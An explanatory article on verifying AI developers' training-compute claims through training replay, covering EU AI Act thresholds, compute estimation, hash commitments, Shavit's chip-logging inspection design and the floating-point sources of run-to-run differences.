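# Replaying AI training runs exactly to verify how much compute they used

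## Compute claims and what a replay can check

Training replay is a proposed way to check a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer keeps a detailed record of the training run. An inspector re-runs parts of the training and compares the results with those the developer saved. If they agree, the inspector has good evidence that the recorded computation took place, and can count how much arithmetic it involved.

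Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. It matters because it is a rough guide to what the model can do, and lawmakers have based legal duties on it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that a chip stores to limited precision.

### Thresholds that rest on self-reporting

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is in force and appears in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider whose model reaches the threshold, or will reach it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider may argue that its model does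 not pose systemic risk. If that fails, it must evaluate the model, report incidents and take cybersecurity measures. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, and a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute.

All of these numbers come from the companies. The European Commission's (2025) July guidelines let providers estimate compute by any method, so long as the result is accurate to within 30% "in the providers' best judgement", and ask them to document their assumptions. A provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Providers give the supporting documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, on request. The summary they must publish covers training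 content, not compute, and developers of closed models seldom disclose their compute voluntarily, so outsiders mostly have to guess.

The Commission does have powers here. It can demand information and evaluate models itself, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a demand for information about compute mostly produces more paper from the same company. An open letter to EU leaders made this complaint in November 2026, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports: the signatories wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. The United States had a similar rule at 10^26 FLOP under an executive order that the government revoked in 2025, and that rule relied on self-reporting too. Peigné-Lefebvre,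 Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint of June 2026, argue that nobody yet has a technical tool for checking such claims. (They are proposing one, so they have some interest in the gap, but the description seems fair.)

The EU threshold may well change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and governments. A higher threshold would exempt some models but would not solve the reporting problem.

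States negotiating a treaty with a rival have even less reason to accept a compute figure without checking it. On 1 December 2026, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report. If such an agreement limited training, the parties would want to check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rated rules on data-centre computation as not yet verifiable, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The report uses two standard terms. The prover is the party that has to show it is complying, here whoever trained the model and makes the claim about it. The verifier is the party that checks, perhaps a regulator or a treaty partner. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both a prover and a verifier.

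### One training step

A language model is a long chain of matrix multiplications with simpler operations in between. Training changes the entries of the matrices, called weights or parameters, a little at a time. Before training starts, the developer splits the training text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and groups the tokens into batches. Each training step uses one batch.

The step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run the batch through the model and obtain, at every position in the text, a probability for each possible next token. Comparing these with the tokens that really came next gives the loss, a single number that is high when the predictions were bad. In the backward pass the chips go through the same layers in reverse and compute the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. Then the optimiser changes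 the weights. The simplest optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale each change. These averages are the optimiser's state, and computing the next step requires them.

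For the purposes of replay, all of this amounts to one function. Write $s_t$ for the optimiser's state, $b_t$ for the batch and $r_t$ for whatever random numbers the step draws:

$$(w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = F(w_t, s_t, b_t, r_t)$$

The method rests entirely on the fact that anyone who has the four inputs and the program $F$ can compute the output again. A major caveat is that chips round their results, and two executions of the same step can round differently. The difference then carries into every later step.

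### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute for a large language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. (The Commission's guidelines give the same formula with $P$ in place of $N$.) The 6 comes straight out of the training step. In the forward pass each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size for each layer, one to get the gradient for the layer's weights and one to pass the gradient down to the layer below, which makes 4 more. The optimiser's own arithmetic happens once per step and not once per token, so with millions of tokens in a batch it hardly registers.

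The formula holds for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. It ignores the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which is a small part of the total for large models at ordinary lengths.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

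$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

This agrees with the total that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote from Meta's own report, and it is nearly four times the EU threshold.

A verifier who can examine the finished weights can count the parameters, $N$, but has no equally simple way to find the number of training tokens, $D$. If the developer of a 405-billion-parameter model claimed 4 trillion tokens instead of the true 15.6 trillion, the formula would give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and the weights file would be the same size either way. Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to total compute. In the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters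 and 3.3 trillion tokens.

The guidelines' second method estimates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the average share of that peak the chips achieved (their utilisation). Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second (an assumed round number), the run would have lasted about 67 days. This method works well for a developer with good logs, but utilisation is hard for an outsider to determine. Someone who knows the chips and the dates but cannot tell 20% utilisation from 40% is uncertain about the compute by a factor of two.

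### The record that a replay needs

Replaying a whole frontier run would take about as much compute as the run itself, so it is only practical for a verifier to replay parts of it. This requires the prover to save checkpoints during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, together with the optimiser's state where replay needs it, and the stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, performs the recorded steps, and checks whether the result matches the checkpoint at the end.

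Verifiers can't simply save a copy of the model at every step and skip the replay, mainly because the copies would take too much storage. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 consecutive steps take 81 terabytes, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate. They rightly regard that as modest next to the storage a large cluster already has, but a run of a million steps would need 810,000 terabytes. Even with a complete set of copies, the verifier still wouldn't know whether each recorded step had really led to the next.

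Besides checkpoints, the verifier needs the batches in their exact order, since the same text in a different order gives different weights. It also needs the random seeds. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and often to shuffle the data. Computers produce these numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a short number, the seed, so anyone with the seed and the procedure can reproduce all of them. Settings, seeds, ordered data and checkpoints together make up the training transcript.

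The prover must fix the transcript before learning which segment the verifier will check, since it could otherwise edit the transcript to pass. Preferably, it does this without handing the transcript over, which is possible with a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns a file of any size into a short string (256 bits for the common SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the prover to that file. When the prover later produces the file, the verifier can hash it and compare the result with the published hash, and a substitute will not pass. The hash does not reveal the contents unless someone can guess them. If they are guessable, such as a short list of settings, the prover mixes in a random string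 before hashing so that an outsider cannot find them by hashing every likely guess.

A Merkle tree lets the prover open one piece of a commitment to a large dataset and leave the rest closed. Suppose the training set consists of a million batches. The prover hashes each batch, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, the root, which it publishes. To show later that a particular batch was in the set, the prover hands over the batch and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes and reveal nothing readable about the other 999,999 batches. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the prover publishes, before training, one hash that covers the architecture and the roots for the dataset and initial weights.

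If a replayed checkpoint differs from the saved one in even one bit out of trillions, their hashes will not match, and the verifier cannot tell from the hashes whether the cause was a rounding difference or fraud. A commitment by itself is also no evidence that any computation took place, since a prover can commit to an invented record as easily as to a real one, so someone still has to do the replay.

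### Who might cheat, and about what

How much work the verifier must do depends on the kind of cheating it expects. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a design for detecting large training runs, assumes the prover is a "covert adversary", one that may gain by breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. This covers a company that wants to keep its licence, or a state that wants to stay in a treaty while its rivals hold back. It excludes a state that withdraws and trains openly, which others could detect without a replay.

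The assumption makes the task easier, because the verifier can deter cheating without catching every instance. As a simple illustration (not Shavit's), suppose the prover gains $B$ if cheating succeeds and loses $L$ if it is exposed, and the chance of exposure is $p$. The prover then gains on average from cheating only if $(1-p)B > pL$, or $p < B/(B+L)$. If $L$ is ten times $B$, a detection chance above roughly 9% is enough to deter cheating. If the prover thinks that a secret model would decide a war, $B$ is far larger than any penalty and $p$ has to be close to 1. A covert adversary can still be powerful. Shavit wants the system to hold up against government hacking groups that are willing to tamper with hardware, software and supply chains.

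A verifier checking a claim about training compute has to establish separately whether the declared run happened as described, how much compute it used, and whether the prover ran anything else.

Replay most directly tests whether the declared run happened. A developer that trained on 15.6 trillion tokens but declared 4 trillion would need a false transcript that runs from the declared starting weights to the real model's weights in about a quarter of the work. Every segment that the verifier might pick would also have to reproduce its own end point. Such a transcript looks very hard to fake, though how hard is a research question. The starting weights need a separate check, because a developer could train weights for months and then declare them "random". Every later segment would replay perfectly, but the earlier months of compute would go uncounted. Under the European Commission's guidelines,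 the total includes compute used to produce pre-existing weights.

Replay helps verify how much compute a run used, but it leaves gaps. A verifier who has re-run a segment knows what operations it contained and can scale up to the whole run. However, the guidelines can count compute that the transcript doesn't contain. Suppose the prover has another model write 100 training samples and keeps only the best 10. Unless the data are publicly accessible, the guidelines count the compute for all 100. A replay of training on the 10 would match bit for bit but would not reveal the other 90.

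Replay alone cannot show whether the prover ran anything else. A prover could pass every test on the declared run while training a second model in another building. Shavit proposes showing that no forbidden run took place partly by proving which runs did, so that the declared work accounts for what the chips were doing. Replay supplies the proofs for the declared runs, but the verifier must also know how many chips the prover has and have some evidence from the chips themselves of what they computed.

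## Shavit's 2023 design for detecting large training runs

Shavit's design detects undeclared training runs by collecting evidence from the chips. Each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the prover must later be able to explain any fingerprint with a training transcript. Inspectors use a registry of chip owners to learn which chips exist and who has them. The design's three stages, at the chip, at the data centre and in the supply chain, depend heavily on one another. Inspectors cannot interpret a fingerprint without a transcript that explains it, and a prover with enough unregistered chips can avoid leaving fingerprints.

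### From the chip's log to the inspector

During training, the weights sit in fast memory attached to each chip. At random times, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) takes a copy of the weights, called a weight snapshot. It hashes the snapshot and keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The log holds only hashes, so it reveals no trade secrets by itself. The timing is random because a prover that knew when to expect a snapshot could load an innocuous model into memory for a few seconds.

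A large model does not fit on one chip. Google's 2022 language model PaLM, for example, has 540 billion parameters, which take up about 1,080 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. One chip's log therefore holds hashes of slices of a model, and the prover has to show where each slice belongs in the full model.

Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs. For every hash in the logs, the owner must produce weights that give that hash, along with the transcript of the training run that produced them. The verifier then tests whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run was within the rules, for instance under a compute limit. If the owner has done a forbidden run, some of its chips hold hashes that don't match any truthful transcript of a permitted run. The owner can then either refuse to account for those hashes, which exposes the violation,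 or submit a spoofed transcript.

The registry is the most conventional part of the design. Chip factories report what they make, owners report sales, and inspectors check that the chips are where the registry lists them. This looks manageable because few factories make the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that were making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and rates a chip registry as "near-term", meaning that it takes engineering effort but no fundamental research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic, estimating that a registry would take less than a year. But its estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11, and it expresses low confidence in most of them.

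### How many chips to inspect

Reading every chip's log would take a lot of work, so Shavit calculates how many chips a verifier has to sample. Suppose a forbidden run needs $C$ FLOP and the prover hides it among $M$ chips. Each chip can do at most $v$ FLOP a day and logs an average of $k$ snapshots a day. The verifier inspects $n$ chips in every period of $T$ days and wants a probability $p$ of finding at least one snapshot from the run.

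At full speed the run takes $C/v$ chip-days, so if it fills the whole period it occupies $C/(vT)$ chips. These make up a fraction $C/(vTM)$ of the total. Some of them may happen to log nothing. With snapshots at random times, the chance that a chip logs none in $T$ days is $e^{-kT}$. A chip picked at random therefore holds a snapshot from the forbidden run with probability

$$q = \frac{C}{vTM}\left(1 - e^{-kT}\right)$$

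All $n$ inspections miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to $1-p$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

One row of Shavit's table concerns a PaLM-sized run among 100,000 chips, with 30-day periods, 0.1 snapshots a day (one every ten days) and 90% detection. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so the $6ND$ formula puts its compute at about 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP. The peak speed of an H100 at the usual 16-bit precision, about 989 trillion operations a second or 8.5 × 10^19 a day, reproduces his figure. The run takes about 29,600 chip-days, which is 986 chips for a month, or just under 1% of the total. About 95% of those chips log at least one snapshot, so $q$ is 0.0094 and

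$$n = \frac{\ln(0.1)}{\ln(1 - 0.0094)} \approx 245$$

More exactly, the figure is between 244 and 245 chips a month, or about 2,980 a year. To have a 90% chance of catching the run, the inspectors read 0.25% of the logs each month.

Both training runs and the stock of chips have grown since 2023. In a stock of a million H100-class chips, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirteen times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, would need 195,000 chips for a month. This raises $q$ to 0.185, so twelve inspections a month are enough.

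The table below gives Shavit's case first and then applies the same formula to some others, always with 30-day periods.

| Compute of the hidden run | Chips in total | Snapshots per chip per day | Detection chance | Chips to inspect per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 245 |
| 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 0.1 | 99% | 490 |
| 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 0.01 | 90% | 900 |
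| 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 2,460 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 12 |

The difficulty of detecting a run by sampling chips depends mostly on the run's size relative to the total stock of chips. Very large runs are easy to detect, but small ones get steadily harder as the stock grows. More frequent snapshots would hardly help in the cases with 0.1 snapshots a day, since 95% of the chips involved already have at least one snapshot in their logs after a month.

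All these figures assume that the prover gets peak speed out of every chip, which no real training run does. This overstates the number of inspections needed, because a less efficient run occupies more chips and leaves more snapshots. At 40% utilisation, the PaLM-sized case needs 98 inspections instead of 245, and the larger one needs 4 instead of 12. The figures can also be too low. If the prover trains at a lower numerical precision at which the chips run twice as fast, the PaLM-sized run needs half as many chips and the verifier has to double its inspections.

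An appendix to the paper considers a prover who splits up the run to avoid detection. Using more chips for less time each makes detection more likely, since more chips then carry a trace of the run. Using fewer chips over a longer time works better for the prover. If the prover spreads the 5 × 10^26 FLOP over ten months on only 19,500 chips, twelve inspections a month have about an 89% chance of catching the run by the end, but only about a 20% chance in the first month. Raising the first-month chance to 90% takes about 123 inspections that month. The number of monthly inspections needed therefore depends on how soon the verifier wants to detect the run, and by the tenth month the prover may already have a very capable model.

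The formula also gives only the chance of finding a snapshot from the forbidden run, and the verifier still has to recognise it as one. More inspections would not reliably make up for a weak test for false transcripts, because the errors are not independent. The same spoofed transcript could explain every snapshot from the run, so a prover with one good forgery could pass any number of inspections.

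### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

The design therefore depends on the verifier being able to test whether a transcript is true, a problem Shavit calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A solution is a protocol in which the prover presents a set of weights and a transcript of the training that supposedly produced them, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier must accept with high probability if the prover really did train the weights as the transcript describes, even though chips introduce some randomness that nobody controls. It must also reject a false transcript with high probability, whatever computationally feasible method the prover used to make it.

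*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives a similar definition, in which the verifier accepts an honest transcript with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and rejects a false one with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both much smaller than 1/2. This definition covers only the training data, whereas Proof-of-Training-Transcript also requires the verifier to check settings such as the learning rate.

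Proof-of-Learning, an older problem in which the trainer must prove ownership of a model, looks similar but is considerably easier. A thief who claims somebody else's model wants to avoid paying for the training, so a protocol for ownership disputes can be satisfactory if faking a transcript costs more than honest training would. A state that hides a forbidden run has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend as much again on the cover-up. It also has the genuine transcript and may only need to alter parts of it.

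To prove ownership, a company also only has to give a plausible training history for the weights that a thief could not, even if other histories could have produced them. Those other histories matter much more when verifying a compute limit. If the prover could find a second dataset and a second, shorter run that actually produce the same weights, every step of the false transcript would replay correctly, and the verifier would certify the wrong amount of compute. Choi and colleagues call the property that rules this out uniqueness. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from the declared training.

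Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, write that the earlier paper "defines, but does not solve" the problem. They offer statistical tests and partial replays, which they do not claim are provably secure. The tests are likely to miss a false transcript that misstates only a few data points. That would be a serious weakness when looking for a hidden backdoor or a copyrighted book, but it matters less when checking compute, because leaving out 0.1% of the training steps changes the total by only 0.1%.

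### Why not just re-run everything?

Shavit argues that the verifier cannot simply repeat the whole training run from the transcript and compare the final weights, for four reasons: secrecy, cost, hardware noise and spoofed transcripts.

A re-run needs the data, code, settings and weights. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, and between rival states they may be military secrets. A prover would lose more by handing them over than by leaving the treaty. Shavit considers zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that could in principle show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but finds them too inefficient for training on this scale. He suggests instead that the two sides do the checking on a neutral cluster they both trust.

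Repeating whole runs would also be expensive. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on compute as all the developers it audits combined.

Hardware noise, the variation in rounding from one execution to the next, would make an exact comparison reject honest provers. This noise now looks avoidable, at least for smaller models, although researchers in 2023 commonly assumed it was not, and Choi and colleagues describe it as irreducible. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports bit-exact replay of all 2,100 steps it tested in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose entire pre-training anyone can repeat bit for bit, though some of its core operations run several times slower than the ordinary versions. Both are far smaller than a frontier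 run, but hardware noise is the one obstacle of the four on which engineers have clearly made progress.

Even if secrecy were not a concern and the verifier could replay the whole run exactly, a prover could still spoof the transcript. It could pass off trained weights as random ones or, more subtly, choose starting weights that look random but are close to the target weights. It could also construct training examples whose gradients push the weights in any direction it chooses, so that a short run on artificial data ends at the same weights as a long run on real data. In all these cases the replay would match the transcript, because the prover lied only about where the starting weights or the data came from.

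The protocol therefore has to restrict which runs count as acceptable. Choi and colleagues do this by preventing the prover from freely choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. The prover must generate both from a seed, which it gets by hashing the whole dataset together with a short random number of its own. Changing even one bit of one example changes the seed, and so changes the starting weights and the data order. Because the prover does not know the weights until it has fixed the examples, it cannot tailor the examples to the weights they will be used to update.

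### Which parts need training to be repeatable

Much of the design would work even if no training run could be repeated exactly. The registry only requires record-keeping. A snapshot is a hash of whatever the chip's memory contains at that moment, and the sampling formula depends on chip-days and snapshot rates, not on replay. Given the hashes of the data, the verifier can also check the seed without replaying the run, by deriving the starting weights and data order again and comparing them with what the prover declared.

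The transcript test needs some repeatability, because a verifier who suspects a segment has to rerun it and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not require bit-for-bit reproduction. It accepts a segment if the difference between the replayed and saved weights is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. However, a tolerance wide enough for the noise in honest runs also leaves a dishonest prover some room to cheat. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the segment, which may be a problem if the prover uses proprietary chips.

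To explain a logged hash, the prover must produce the exact bits that the chip hashed. If the 195,000 chips in the 5 × 10^26 FLOP example log independently, at 0.1 snapshots a day each, some chip logs a snapshot every four or five seconds on average. The prover does not know which chips the inspectors will choose, so it has to be ready to explain every snapshot. It could save a copy of the chip's slice of the model each time, at up to 80 gigabytes a copy, or as much as 1.6 million gigabytes a day. Alternatively, it could keep ordinary checkpoints and regenerate the weights for a particular moment if an inspector asks. This takes far less storage, but it only works if the replay is bit-exact.

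### Gaps in the design

One gap is chips made before the system began, which have no logging firmware unless someone installs it. The registry also may not record where they are. How much this matters depends on the size of run the verifier wants to detect. With Nvidia's older A100 chips at their peak of 312 trillion operations a second, a PaLM-sized run would take about 3,100 chips for a month. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would take about 618,000 for a month, or 51,000 for a year. A state could plausibly lose track of 3,100 old chips, but it is much less likely to lose track of 51,000 and their power supply. The gap should also shrink as old chips wear out and the largest runs grow.

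A small secret cluster can still help a cheater. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a prover that does forbidden research on hidden chips and then carries out the large training run on monitored ones, where the run looks normal. It also notes that how well monitoring works depends on what share of the relevant chips it covers. In the formula, $M$ counts only the chips that inspectors can sample, so a run on any other chips has no chance of being detected.

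Exemptions have a similar effect. Many AI chips do other work, such as scientific simulation or serving finished models to customers, and their owners have good reasons not to want firmware copying their memory. If the rules exempt these chips, a prover can label chips as exempt and then train on them. The verifier therefore needs another way to make sure that exempt chips aren't used for training. One later idea is to limit the network between small groups of chips so much that training across groups becomes impractically slow.

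The firmware may be the weakest point. The prover owns the chips, keeps them in its own building and may have a government's engineers to work on them. If it can replace the firmware with a version that skips snapshots or logs harmless weights, the real $k$ for its chips is zero and the inspection formula no longer applies. Ansari notes that the H100 has some protection, with keys fused in at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and a way to report to outsiders which firmware it is running. But its makers designed these features for cloud customers, and Ansari sees a substantial gap between that and resistance to a state with physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers operating licences enforced by firmware on today's chips, which would rely on the same protections, very unlikely to be secure against states,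 although cameras and tamper-evident seals might help.

Ansari places the snapshot and transcript scheme in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that logging weights on the chip would take one to five years to develop and Proof-of-Training-Transcript one to three years, and that re-running parts of a training run could be ready in under a year. These estimates are guesses, and the last one covers only the replay. A verifier that can replay segments but cannot trust the logs can check only the runs that the prover declares.

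In some kinds of training, a prover cannot commit to the transcript in advance. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, some process scores them, and the model trains on the results. The data for step 1,000 depend on the weights at step 999, so there is no dataset to hash at the start, and the defence based on the seed fails. Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle data that arrive in large batches by deriving a new seed from each batch, as long as each batch is too big for the prover to search through its possible orderings. They say the protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, and leave that problem to future work.

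## Why two runs of the same training differ

Even if the prover is honest and the chips work correctly, a verifier can replay a segment with the right checkpoint, data, settings and seeds and get different weights from the ones the prover saved. This is because chips round the result of nearly every addition, the rounding errors depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change from one run to the next.

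### Rounding makes the order matter

FP16 is a common format that stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the scale and ten for the digits. The largest number it can hold is 65,504, and at that size neighbouring FP16 numbers are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show what this does to the sum of 65504, −65504 and 1:

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 65504 - 65504 = 0$$

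In the second line, −65504 + 1 should be −65503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the chip rounds to the nearest one it can, −65504, and the 1 is lost. Each addition is correct under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which specifies the result of every single addition but not the order in which a program should add up a list. Floating-point addition is not associative, so that order can change the total.

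The order of addition can change the result even when the numbers are far from the format's limit. BF16, another 16-bit format, covers a much wider range than FP16 but has only seven bits for the digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Starting with 256 and adding 1 four times gives 256, but adding the four 1s first and then adding 256 gives 260.

Chips usually keep running totals in FP32, which has 23 bits for the digits. This makes the errors far smaller but doesn't eliminate them, even if the program then rounds the total back to 16 bits. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. The true sum is almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring FP16 numbers, 23.375 and 23.390625. Adding in one order gives an FP32 total that rounds down, and adding in another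 gives one that rounds up, so a tiny difference between the FP32 totals becomes a full FP16 step.

A matrix multiplication consists of many such sums. Each entry of the result comes from multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other, term by term, and adding the products. Badash and colleagues give a four-term example with the row (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and the column (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001). The correct answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.0020, and its L40S returns 0. In a large language model, a single entry can be the sum of thousands of terms.

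### What sets the order

The lowest level is inside the chip. Nvidia's chips do most of their matrix arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply and add small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that a tensor core on an A100 adds eight BF16 products to a running total at once, and that one instruction chains two of these operations. The circuit aligns the products with the largest one and cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window. Software can't change any of this, but other generations of chip may use different groupings.

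In the four-term example, including 65504 makes the window cut off anything below about 0.002. If an A100 had processed all four products together, it should therefore have lost both 0.001s and returned 0 as well. Badash and colleagues also found that tensor cores have the same structure in both chips' generations. The two chips may therefore have given different results because software arranged the numbers differently, not because of their circuits.

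Chips also approximate some functions. The IEEE 754 standard lets manufacturers decide how to compute exponentials, for instance. Nvidia's chips compute exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots with special circuits and lookup tables. Cankaya found that the results differ from the correctly rounded values by up to two units in the last place. A given chip makes the same error every time. Software libraries compute sines and cosines, which many language models use to encode word positions, and a new version of a library can change the last digit for some inputs.

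Above the level of a single instruction, software controls the order in which numbers are added. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the chip, and Nvidia's cuBLAS library has many kernels for matrix multiplication. Which one runs depends on the shapes of the matrices, the number format and the version of the library. Some kernels work through each sum from beginning to end, while others use split-K, which cuts a long sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and then adds the partial results. Adding a sequence to a batch changes the shape of the matrices, which can lead the library to use a different kernel and so change the order of addition even for the sequences that were already there. Deep learning frameworks can also choose kernels by autotuning, which means timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) mentions autotuning as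 a cause of differences between runs in its review of earlier work. If two candidates are about equally fast, a small timing fluctuation at the start can determine which one the program uses from then on.

With atomic additions, the order of addition can change even when the kernel stays the same. A chip runs thousands of threads in parallel, and sometimes many of them have to contribute to one number. The simplest approach is to let each thread add its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that every contribution is counted, but it doesn't enforce an order. Which thread arrives first depends on memory delays, the contents of the caches and the clock speed, which the chip may lower to avoid overheating. The same kernel with the same inputs can therefore return different sums on the same chip.

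Training a large model also requires chips to communicate. When chips each hold part of a sum, they combine the parts in an operation called an all-reduce. The order in which the parts are added can depend on how many chips take part, how the network connects them and which algorithm the communication software uses. *OPEN-1B* used six machines for training and needed a deterministic all-reduce to combine sums across them. Together, its reproducibility measures made training about five times as expensive.

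Training runs also differ because some randomness is deliberate. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang et al., 2022) lists random starting weights, shuffling of the data, random alterations to training examples, and random layers such as dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. Fixed seeds make all of these repeatable if every source has one and the program draws its random numbers in the same order. It is easy to miss a source of randomness. For example, if several processes load data in parallel and the program takes whichever batch is ready first, the order of the data depends on timing even when every process has a fixed seed.

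### Nondeterminism and non-invariance

An operation is nondeterministic if it can give different results with the same inputs, hardware and software, because the result depends on timing. Atomic additions of floating-point numbers are an example. An operation is deterministic but non-invariant if it gives the same result every time under fixed conditions, but a different result when something that shouldn't matter mathematically changes, such as the batch size or the type of chip. Examples include tensor cores, approximate exponentials and kernels chosen by matrix shape.

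Non-invariance and atomic additions look alike to someone who compares two sets of weights without knowing how the runs differed, but they need very different remedies. The prover can deal with non-invariance by recording the run's conditions, which adds very little to the transcript. Recording is impractical for atomic additions, because the transcript would have to list the order in which threads finished for every such sum in the run. The prover instead has to replace them with an operation that adds in a fixed order, which is usually slower.

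Cankaya's experiments suggest that what Shavit calls "hardware-level noise" can be avoided, at least for inference, where a finished model reads and writes text and its weights stay fixed. He ran unmodified versions of two popular inference programs on various Nvidia chips, without switching on any determinism settings, and repeated the same computations. When the chip type, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same, the outputs matched in every bit, even if the second run used a different physical card of the same type.

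The only exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced the variation to particular kernels that use atomic additions when converting the integers back. One model, Qwen 3 8B, gave identical outputs with one kernel and varying outputs with another. Atomic additions were the only true source of nondeterminism he observed.

Many changes to the conditions did alter the results, as his tests show:

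| Change between two inference runs | Effect |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same type | Identical |
| Different text in the other sequences of the batch | Identical |
| More chips, with each holding different layers | Identical |
| More chips, with several sharing the work of one layer | Different |
| More sequences in the batch | Often different, but identical when the model reads in prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens |
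| Nvidia's CUDA software from 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | Identical |
| CUDA from 11.8 to 12.1, on an A100 | Internal values differ by 1–5% |
| Another type of chip | Different |

An earlier post on these experiments, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, reports that running several streams of work on a chip at once did not change the results. This is fairly good evidence that general "noise" does not cause the differences between runs, because a busy chip changes the timing of everything on it.

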